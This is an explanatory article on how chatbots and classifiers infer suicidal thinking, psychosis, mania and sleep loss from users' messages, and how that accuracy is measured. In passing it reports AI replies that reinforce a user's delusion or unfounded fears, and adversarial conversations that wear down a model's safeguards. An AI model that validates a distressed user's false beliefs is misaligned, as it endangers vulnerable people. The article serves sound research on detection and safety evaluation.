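# The accuracy and ethics of language models inferring users' mental states from conversation

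## What it means to infer a mental state from a conversation

Inferring a mental state means judging a person's psychological condition from what they write or how they write it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can do this while producing a reply, and companies also run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on the same conversations. The states considered here are suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania and severe lack of sleep, each of which can put a person in danger. A flag is a system's mark that a message, conversation or account shows one of these states, and it can change what the system does next. How often flags are right can be measured, but whether a company may draw such conclusions about people who never asked for an assessment, and then act on them, is a question of law and ethics.

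OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive day and night, because after two nights without sleep they have realised that they are invincible. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or might "infer play" and reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company wanted ChatGPT to explain instead that going without sleep is dangerous, and to recommend rest before anything else.

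The user has named no diagnosis, and a system could draw different conclusions from the message. The user may be joking, trying out a character for a story, or giddy from lack of sleep. High energy, little sleep and a sense of special power also fit mania, and a fixed belief in one's own invincibility could be a delusion, which would point to psychosis. Drugs can cause similar symptoms. A system might go further and infer bipolar disorder, which is a claim about the person's life and not just about this week. Or it might make no psychiatric inference and conclude only that an exhausted person may be about to drive. Several of these can be true at once. The reply OpenAI proposed is a sensible answer to most of them, so a system can sometimes respond well without settling which is right.

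### The four states

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is a symptom, not a diagnosis, and can occur in people who have no mental disorder. The Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), a set of interview questions, begins with a question about passive ideation, which is a wish to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, lists the full scale's five levels: a wish to be dead, non-specific thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent together with a plan. People do not move through these levels in order. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that a person can move towards crisis and back, sometimes within a single conversation. They also distinguish suicidal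 ideation from self-injury without intent to die, which some people use to relieve emotional pain, though the two often occur in the same person.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes its typical signs as delusions and hallucinations. People with delusions hold false beliefs, for example that people on television are sending them special messages. People with hallucinations see or hear things that others do not. Speech may also become incoherent. Changes in behaviour often come first, such as suspiciousness, withdrawal from other people, unusually intense ideas and disrupted sleep.

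Mania is a sustained period of abnormally high or irritable mood with a marked increase in activity. NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder* lists symptoms including racing thoughts, fast talk that jumps between subjects, a feeling of unusual importance or power, and a decreased need for sleep. In bipolar I disorder, manic episodes last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least seven days, unless the symptoms are so severe that the person needs hospital care sooner. Hypomania, the milder form, can leave people feeling very good and productive and unaware that anything is wrong, even though their friends notice the change. Severe mania can bring psychotic symptoms, which tend to match the mood. For example, the person may falsely believe that they are famous or have special powers.

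Sleep deprivation, by contrast, is a bodily condition that affects mood and thought. *Sleep Deprivation and Deficiency*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), compares the need for sleep to the needs for food, drink and air. About one in three American adults report too little rest or sleep. People short of sleep react more slowly, make more mistakes, and have trouble making decisions and controlling their emotions. They may not realize they are impaired, and NHLBI gives the example of sleepy drivers who feel able to drive, although lack of sleep impairs driving at least as much as being drunk does.

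Clinicians assess the first three states through an interview in which they ask direct questions, follow up on the answers and take a history. They use medical tests mainly to rule out other causes. A chatbot can ask questions too, but a classifier that reads a finished transcript has only what the user typed. Sleep deprivation depends on how long someone has slept, and a text-based system must rely on the user's report of that or guess from the writing.

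The four states also overlap, so a single clue is weak evidence for any one of them. Two nights without sleep are sleep deprivation by definition, but they can also cause psychosis or may reflect the disrupted sleep that precedes it. They could equally be a symptom of mania, in which the telling feature is a reduced need for sleep, so that the person sleeps little without feeling tired. The would-be driver's message is consistent with all of these explanations.

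### Disclosure, inference and diagnosis

A disclosure is the user's own statement that they have a condition or are in a state. Someone who writes "I have bipolar disorder" has disclosed a condition, and someone who writes "I want to kill myself" has disclosed a state. The driver disclosed only two nights without sleep, so mania or psychosis would be the system's inference.

The distinction between disclosure and inference matters for consent, since a person who discloses something has at least chosen to mention it. It also matters for accuracy, though disclosure does not make inference unnecessary. A person who mentions bipolar disorder may be well today, and a denial can be false. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was actively thinking of suicide when he told a chatbot that he was not suicidal and was asking for research purposes.

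People also cannot disclose a diagnosis they have not received. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients for psychosis linked to chatbot use. They found it rare overall and most common in people having their first psychotic episode (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). First-episode patients made up 61% of the cases (Dolan, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, 2026). Many of them probably had no diagnosis of psychosis to mention when the trouble began, so a system that waited for disclosure would miss them.

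A mental state also differs from a disorder. Mania is an episode, whereas bipolar disorder is an illness that usually needs lifelong treatment. A person can have psychosis without ever being diagnosed with schizophrenia or anything else, and NIMH notes that clinicians typically diagnose a mental illness such as schizophrenia only after excluding causes like sleep loss, medication and drugs. NIMH also warns that clinicians can mistake bipolar disorder for schizophrenia when psychotic symptoms are present, and advises looking at the illness's course over days and weeks instead of at current symptoms alone. One conversation rarely shows that course, so it may support a claim about how someone seems now but gives very little ground for a claim about what illness they have.

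### Recognising, predicting and replying

Recognizing that a person is having suicidal thoughts is a different task from predicting that they will attempt suicide, and researchers check the answers against different facts. They score recognition against a judgment of the person's present state, such as a clinician's rating, and prediction against whether the person later attempts suicide.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Only about 6% to 17% of the people classed as high risk later died by suicide or were treated in hospital for self-harm, and the reviewers judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. These results provide almost no evidence about whether a program can recognise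 suicidal thoughts in a message, because the review excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal ideation.

Even a classifier that recognised suicidal thoughts perfectly would predict deaths badly, since most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

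*Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a literature review, describes a study that predicted with 80% accuracy whether Reddit users would start posting in a forum for people considering suicide. The study predicted posts, which may well be a sign of distress, rather than suicide attempts.

Replying well is a separate skill from inferring a mental state, and published tests of it are easy to misread. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd et al., 2025) examined the replies of one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b. The model's first reply acknowledged the risk 85% of the time when the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% of the time when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The replies alone don't show whether the model failed to detect the second kind of risk, or detected it but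 left it unmentioned because of its training.

High scores are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new version of GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the company's desired behaviour in difficult mental health conversations. This score measures only the model's replies. A related test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* checks that the model does not produce disallowed content when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A model could pass this test by being careful with every user, without distinguishing manic users from cheerful ones.

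A model can also recognize a user's mental state correctly and still respond poorly. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) treats recognition and response as distinct tasks, and points out that models that can judge whether a response is appropriate don't necessarily produce appropriate responses themselves. A system might correctly identify suicidal intent, show a hotline number and end the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that this is clinically adequate support.

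### How to measure recognition

Take 100 invented people, of whom 10 are in the state that a system looks for. The system flags 17 of them.

| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is how common the state is in the group (10 in 100, or 10%). Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags (8 of 10, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (81 of 90, or 90%). Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of flags that are correct (8 of 17, or about 47%). So this system is wrong about slightly more than half of the people it flags, even though its sensitivity and specificity look respectable.

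Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is a poor measure here. The system judges 89 of 100 people correctly, but a useless system that flagged nobody would judge 90 correctly.

Many papers report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The invented system has an F1 of about 0.59. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everyone when the state is uncommon. But F1 ignores the 81 people whom the system rightly left alone, and it weighs a missed case the same as a false alarm, though people may weigh them very differently in practice. F1 also depends on the base rate. If half of the 100 people were in the state, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.84. An F1 score from a test set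 with equal numbers of cases and non-cases is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would work on ordinary users.

### From social media posts to chatbots

Researchers began inferring mental states from social media posts in the early 2010s. The studies listed in *Anxious Depression Prediction in Real-time Social Data* (2019) include a 2013 model for detecting depression on Twitter and a 2014 classifier for post-traumatic stress disorder. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) credits De Choudhury and colleagues with showing that language on Twitter correlates with clinical assessments of depression, and Coppersmith and colleagues with laying the groundwork for a series of shared tasks, in which research teams work on the same problem. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* reports accuracies of 72% to 81% for three early studies that used questionnaires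 to establish who was depressed, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of participants were depressed. Other studies relied on users who said they had been diagnosed. Nadeem, Horn and colleagues collected such users for *Identifying Depression on Twitter* (2016), in the hope of estimating risk even before onset, and *SMHD* (2018) extended the use of self-reported diagnoses to many conditions. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) found that classifiers built on such substitutes for a clinical assessment did well on data like their own but poorly on patients with a clinical diagnosis.

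The social media researchers chose a condition, gathered posts and analysed them afterwards, whereas a general-purpose chatbot receives messages on every subject, some of them from people in crisis, and has to answer at once. Saltz and Leibowicz describe chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people, whatever their makers intended. They contrast them with search engines, which have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade but do not draw users into an ongoing relationship. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive language. Its first safeguards focused on acute self-harm, but by October 2025 it had extended the work to psychosis and mania and made such emergencies a standard part of safety testing for its future models. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs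 of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

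## How words become a flag, and who says the flag is right

A classifier turns a text into numbers, computes a score from them and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The operators choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more true cases but also flags more people who are well. The meaning of a flag also depends on what the operators have the system read, how much text it assesses at once and what does the assessing.

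### Inputs, units and judges

The most obvious input is content, such as a statement that the writer wants to die. Style can matter too, for example a flat tone or sudden jumps between subjects. Timing may help detect states that hardly show in a single message. Someone who writes at four in the morning for five nights running could be manic or short of sleep, though they could also work night shifts. The input can also come from outside a chat. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a 2026 review of 201 studies by Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, mentions a web app that lets doctors monitor patients' suicidal thoughts through data from their smartphone keyboards.

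A chatbot may also carry information over from earlier sessions. *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling chatbot, tested in Korean, that builds a structured psychological profile of the user as they talk and asks questions to fill the gaps. In a trial with 27 participants, a certified counsellor judged that the design substantially improved the chatbot's understanding of people's core problems. But memory can also preserve mistakes. A chatbot that wrongly concludes in March that someone is manic may treat their good mood in June as a relapse.

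A flag may apply to a message, a conversation or a whole account. "I'm done" is ambiguous alone. An hour of earlier messages expressing despair could settle what it means, but a system that scores each message separately doesn't use them. Judging a whole account adds evidence, though some of it is out of date. Waiting for more text also delays the flag. Bleuze and colleagues describe eRisk, a series of contests in detecting conditions such as depression from people's Reddit posts, and a measure that penalizes systems for needing many posts as well as for being wrong.

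The chatbot itself may assess the user's mental state. It has the whole conversation available when it replies, but it usually leaves no separate record of its assessment, so nobody can count its mistakes directly. A separate classifier does leave a record, and a small one needs little enough computing power to run on every conversation. A larger model can read transcripts afterwards and give reasons for its classification. Human reviewers are too few to read everything, so they mostly see conversations that a machine has flagged or someone has reported. A company can estimate its system's positive predictive value by checking flagged conversations, but it can't estimate sensitivity from them because they don't include the cases the system missed.

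### The suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai

Anthropic's post *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot service, for moments when outside help could be useful. When it finds one, the user sees a banner pointing to helplines. The classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's *Protocol for Addressing Expressions of Suicidal Ideation, Suicide, and Self-Harm Risk*, it also flags users who want advice on helping someone else in distress.

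A man in despair, a novelist and a worried sister could all set off the same detection system, and each flag would be correct by the system's own design. The flag means that crisis resources might be useful in the conversation, not that the user is suicidal, so counting flags would overestimate the number of suicidal users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 flags fall on people with suicidal thoughts, 45 on fiction or people helping others, and 5 on nothing relevant. The positive predictive value is 95% if the target is "resources might help" and 50% if the target is suicidal ideation.

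One argument for the broad target is that people can present their own danger as research or as a story. A classifier that never flagged fiction would miss those who present it as a story.

Claude also assesses the conversation, since Anthropic trains it to detect distress and respond with care. Reports from users or third parties go through a separate internal procedure that assesses how specific and imminent the risk is. If a user says they are under 18, a classifier flags this for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Unlike the crisis banner, which responds to a conversation, this process acts on the account.

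The test results Anthropic published alongside this description concern Claude's replies. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of synthetic single messages that showed clear risk. In longer test conversations, it did so in 86% of scenarios. It scored 91% when it took over real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly. Neither document gives the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so an outsider cannot tell from them how many people in crisis never see the banner.

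### What models weigh

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the transcripts of interviews with 555 adults. The interviewers had asked about stressful experiences, coping and support from others, but not directly about symptoms. For each disorder, a model had to write a short rationale and then answer yes or no. The reference labels were the same people's diagnoses from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), in which a trained interviewer works through the official criteria for each disorder.

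The results were modest. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for the three specific conditions, with 86% for depression, 81% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 72% for anxiety disorders. But only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a program that always answered no would have been right about 85% of the time. For anxiety disorders, the same program would have been right 73% of the time, more often than any of the models. The paper's Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, ranged from 0.16 to 0.38.

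To examine the cases GPT-4.1 Mini had missed, the researchers counted the words in its rationales that concerned symptoms, impaired functioning or protective circumstances, such as coping well and having supportive friends. For anxiety and PTSD, the rationales contained more symptom language in missed cases than in detected ones. The missed anxiety cases also had more protective language. Across the three conditions, the model was more likely to say that a person had the condition when its rationale contained more impairment language, and less likely when it contained more protective language. The model seems to have identified the symptoms but given them less weight because the person was managing.

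Functioning matters to diagnosis, so it was reasonable for the model to consider it. But people can hold down a job and see their friends while seriously unwell, and a chatbot that relies too heavily on functioning would tend to miss them. Hypomania could be especially easy to overlook for this reason.

Zhu and colleagues stress that a written rationale may not match the computation that produced the answer. Counting keywords is also crude, because a rationale that names symptoms to rule them out could score highly for symptom evidence. This may partly explain the study's odd finding that, for all three conditions, more symptom language made a yes less likely.

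Tone can mislead too. *Menta* (2025), a paper on small language models that run on a user's own device, credits a model in one case study with correctly treating a measured tone and a lack of impulsive language as signs of low stress. In another case study, a model mistook acute physical pain for psychological distress. Calmness was a useful clue in the first case, but someone who has calmly settled on a suicide plan would give the same impression.

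### Reading a model's picture of its user

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on its written reasons. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on the open model Llama 2 Chat to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each probe multiplies 5,120 activations by learned weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

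p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The team could also change the chatbot's answers by shifting the activations in a chosen direction. When they shifted them toward low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

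Chen and colleagues had no suitable set of real chats labelled with these facts, so they trained the probes on conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat played users of a given kind. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a simple classifier using only words and letter sequences, without a language model, scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations, about as well as the probes. The wording alone was enough to identify the kind of user being played, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model forms a representation of its user. The steering results are somewhat better evidence that it does, because a change inside the model altered its answers.

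Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoided scripted users by giving a model a conversation, asking it multiple-choice questions about the user and recording the probability it assigned to each answer. They then trained a 128-number summary of the model's activations so that a copy of the model, given the summary but not the conversation, would answer the questions in the same way. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on prompts that contained an explicit cue about the user. These probes reached an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the new method's data scored between 0.66 and 0.72 on natural conversations.

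*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes decoders trained to extract a model's beliefs about the user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly. Because they target the model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true, the method is unsuitable for measuring accuracy, but it may be useful for auditing the unstated judgments a chatbot makes while it replies. In the paper's psychiatric example, an assistant infers that a user is paranoid and goes on to reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

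*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) tests probes for self-harm, trained on four small models and two sets of social media posts. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen self-harm post scores higher than a randomly chosen other post. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and the probes reached 0.70 to 0.82 on one set and 0.92 to 0.97 on the other.

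On the harder set, the false alarms were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The misses mostly involved figurative language, news or legal contexts, and pop culture references. The probes seem to have detected self-harm as a topic more reliably than distress in the writer. Switching datasets also changed every model's score by more than the gap between the best and worst models on either dataset. A score can therefore depend more on the posts and their labels than on the model.

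### What the reference labels measure

Many datasets rely on self-reported diagnoses. The first eRisk depression dataset, as Bleuze and colleagues describe it, had 892 Reddit users. The organisers counted 137 as depressed because those users had written that they had been diagnosed. "I think I have depression" did not qualify. The other 755 were random users and some people who posted in a depression forum without stating a diagnosis. This kind of label identifies people who have a diagnosis and chose to announce it, so some of the 755 may well have been depressed.

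The label also gives little indication of when a person was unwell. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers apply a single disclosure to text written over varying lengths of time, and have not examined how this affects their models. The same label can therefore cover a person's good and bad months, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to judge how someone is tonight.

Forum membership is even weaker evidence, because people may post in a depression forum when they are worried about a relative. A classifier can also score well by learning the forum's usual topics and vocabulary.

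*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers built on such substitutes did poorly on real patients. It attributed the failure to unrepresentative samples and to substitutes that may not have captured the illness at all. *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found that models also performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. Confounding factors in the data could lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers worked. Both studies predate current chatbots, but a more capable model does not solve the problem, because if the labels are wrong, a model can improve its score by learning the errors.

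Other researchers ask crowd workers or clinicians to rate the texts. These ratings record how a text looks to a reader, which is a fair target for a system that should notice what an attentive reader would. But the reader cannot see what the writer left out, and the ratings depend on the instructions. Some annotators in the studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed went by the presence of keywords. One study's guidelines graded the level of depression by reports of suicidal thoughts and plans, so its "depression" label partly measured suicidality.

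Medical records contain clinicians' written conclusions, but only about people who received care. Someone in a first psychotic episode may have no record yet. A structured interview such as the SCID gives a firmer diagnosis, but that diagnosis describes the person, whether or not the text shows signs of the disorder. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, some participants with a disorder may have said nothing in the stress interview that revealed it, so a careful clinician with only the transcript might also have missed them.

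When a language model writes the vignettes, the label is certain because the model wrote the text to fit it, but the text may be unrealistically easy. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the word-counting classifier also partly learned GPT-3.5's writing habits from the role-played conversations about age, gender and socioeconomic status. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. A high score on vignettes may therefore show only that a system recognises distress as another model portrays it.

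Weak labels are common. Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024, about two thirds of which used social media posts. In 68% of them, the researchers labelled their data by a method of their own or did not specify one. Only 8.5% stated that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. Depression was covered in 148 studies, suicide risk in 47, bipolar disorder in 13, and schizophrenia and related conditions in 11. Sleep problems were not among the review's 15 groups of conditions. The reviewers knew of no system from these studies that had reached routine care.

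Most of these studies used BERT, a far smaller and older language model than those behind today's chatbots, so the review is a poor guide to what current systems can do. It does show how little well-labelled data exists for testing them, especially on psychosis, mania and sleep loss.

### When clinicians disagree

Researchers often treat a clinician's rating as the best available label for a text, but two clinicians can read the same message differently. Bleuze and colleagues found that only 8 of the 201 studies mentioned possible bias in the annotations, a category that includes low agreement between raters.

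Suppose that clinicians A and B read the same 100 messages, and each marks 10 as showing suicidal thoughts. Both mark the same 6 messages, each marks 4 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 86. They agree on 92 messages out of 100, which sounds excellent. But if each had marked 10 messages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

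κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A program that copied clinician A exactly would perform as well as a trained professional, but scored against B's labels it would have a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 60%. A second program might score 90% against B because it has learned B's habits, such as marking every passive wish to be dead. We can't tell from these scores whether the second program is better than the first at finding people who are suicidal.

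Researchers can ask several clinicians to rate each message and take the majority view. This gives a steadier label, and if the clinicians' errors are independent, the panel may be closer to the truth than any one of its members. A program could then agree with the panel better than a typical clinician does, so disagreement between individuals does not strictly limit how well a program can perform. But a majority vote treats a three-to-two split as if it were certain. Dropping disputed messages would raise the score by removing hard cases that a deployed system would still have to handle.

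Agreement among clinicians does not guarantee that they are right either. Clinicians who read the same transcript all lack the information it leaves out, so if the user has hidden a suicide plan, they may all wrongly judge the user safe.

A program's score against clinicians' labels means little without a measure of how well the clinicians agreed with one another on the same messages. A program with a kappa of 0.55 against one clinician is doing about as well as another clinician would if clinicians typically reach 0.56 with each other, but badly if they typically reach 0.9.

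## Detecting suicidal thoughts

### What people write and what they leave out

Some people write outright that they want to die, which a program can easily recognise. Others express it indirectly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that feeling like a burden on others and feeling that one doesn't belong can together lead to a desire for death. A person can express both feelings without mentioning death. Their primer also lists looser cues, such as heavier use of personal pronouns and emotional words. None of these cues is specific to suicide. Someone who has just lost a job may feel like a burden on their family and have no wish to die, and almost anyone describing a bad week will use many personal pronouns.

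Training data for indirect signals is hard to find. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation* that existing datasets come mainly from public forums where people seek help, such as Reddit. These datasets miss the subtle or conflicted ways people often express suicidal thoughts in private conversations, so the team created more than 1,200 test cases that simulate implicit suicidal thinking.

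A classifier trained on forum posts can also learn misleading associations. Depression and relationship problems are so common in posts labelled suicidal that the classifier may treat them as sufficient evidence of suicidal thoughts, as Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) explain in *Beyond Accuracy*. Racism and immigration appear rarely, so it may overlook a suicidal person whose despair centres on a deportation order. When the researchers added synthetic posts on neglected topics to the training data, the classifier's internal representations of immigration, family issues and financial crisis became more distinct. This is encouraging, but it does not by itself show that the classifier misses fewer suicidal people.

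The most serious gap is the information people leave out, especially past suicide attempts and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no way to ask for medical history safely and in compliance with US health privacy law. Isolation, recent legal trouble and access to lethal means also matter, but people may not mention them either.

A clinician would fill these gaps by asking, and so would lay volunteers trained in QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), a method of asking someone directly about suicidal thoughts, persuading them to accept help and referring them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots could take on this role. A chatbot that asks "Are you thinking about suicide?" has less need to guess from the user's pronouns, although the user may still lie.

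Sometimes, though, people tell a chatbot things they have told no one else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her therapist could have asked all the right questions and still not have learned about them.

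### Long conversations

Many tests of chatbots use one message at a time, as *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) does. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still recognise suicidal thoughts deep into a conversation. The researchers inserted 400 clinician-validated statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at depths from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then did the same yes-or-no classification. The team registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

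The clinicians' mean F1 was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Models in every family got worse as the conversation went on. Larger and newer models scored higher than smaller and older ones, but they declined too. A score from single messages therefore overstates how well a model will do an hour into a conversation. But eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns.

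The researchers then tested 12 of the top models at up to 1,500 turns, with different kinds of conversation leading up to the statement. The changes in F1 depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length. F1 dropped most in adversarial conversations, which are designed to undermine a model's safeguards.

Restating the classification instruction raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts and recovered a median of 89% of the loss. In adversarial conversations, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38% of the loss.

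The recovery in therapy transcripts suggests that the models could still recognise a suicidal statement but no longer applied the instruction reliably after so much other text. If so, a separate classifier that receives its instruction with every message should avoid much of the problem. A chatbot in a long conversation is more exposed to it, unless its operator repeats the instruction. Repetition seems to be much less effective when a conversation has been used deliberately to steer the model away from its intended behaviour.

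The researchers inserted each statement into an existing transcript, so the earlier turns were mostly a distraction. The study therefore measures how well models resist distraction. In a real conversation, earlier messages come from the same person and may be evidence of whether they are suicidal, so a chatbot also needs to take them into account.

A person can also deteriorate without writing anything that resembles one of the 400 statements. The viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk often accumulates over long conversations, through compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. Safety tests mostly score a single end point after one or a few turns, so they are badly suited to detecting this decline.

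Judging how much danger someone is in appears to be harder than spotting a suicidal statement. *Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring in Crisis Text Line Users* compared language models' ratings of 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis helpline with those of four experts. According to the study's appendix, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, models that reasoned step by step missed more than half of the high-risk cases (sensitivity 0.44) and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the rest (specificity 0.81). The task was demanding because everyone in these chats had contacted a crisis service, and the models had to pick out the people in most danger. But a chatbot company would face the same difficulty if it wanted to adjust its responses to the degree of risk.

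### Twenty thousand real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself is supposed to recognise risk and offer crisis resources. A separate classifier monitors the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies, and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms suicide risk. The classifier first uses a fast model to flag anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model to remove false alarms.

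The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model acting as a judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-injury. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third psychologist settled any disagreement.

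| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's threshold for a flag | 1 of 4 runs | 3 of 4 runs | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed cases the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases in which Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

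The researchers raised the threshold in December because the lower one had sent the psychologists more false alarms than they could keep up with.

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and in 77 of them the chatbot, Ash, gave crisis resources anyway. The three failures all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user had typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without listing any resources, and the user later left grateful feedback saying the urge had passed. The study counted this last conversation as a failure, though that is debatable.

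The classifier's sensitivity is uncertain because this part of the audit did not check the 456 conversations the classifier had flagged. If all those flags were correct, the classifier caught 456 of 536 cases, or 85%. False alarms among the 456 would lower that figure, as would any cases that both the classifier and the judge missed.

The study's headline failure rate of 0.38% understates the rate among real cases. It divides the three failures by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which the psychologists found no suicidal ideation or self-injury. These 264 lower the rate because a user who was never in danger can't be left without help. Among real cases, the rate is between 0.6%, if all 456 of the classifier's flags were right, and just under 4%, if none were.

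None of this covers people the judge missed. To look for them, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. They found six with suicidal ideation or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, and Ash had provided crisis resources every time.

The researchers found no failures in 600 conversations and calculated with 95% confidence that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. They used the rule of three, by which the rate of something that has not happened in n tries is probably below 3/n. But only 1% of the conversations contained a case, so failing in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failing about half of the people at risk. The judge's sensitivity has a similarly wide range, from 54% to 100%. Six cases are too few to determine how often the system misses someone. Because the problem is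 rare, auditors would have to read many thousands of random conversations to get a much better estimate.

One conversation shows why the two layers can disagree. A user had explained a private code to Ash in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for how close the user was to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they did not mention suicide or self-harm. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

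### Tests that grade the reply

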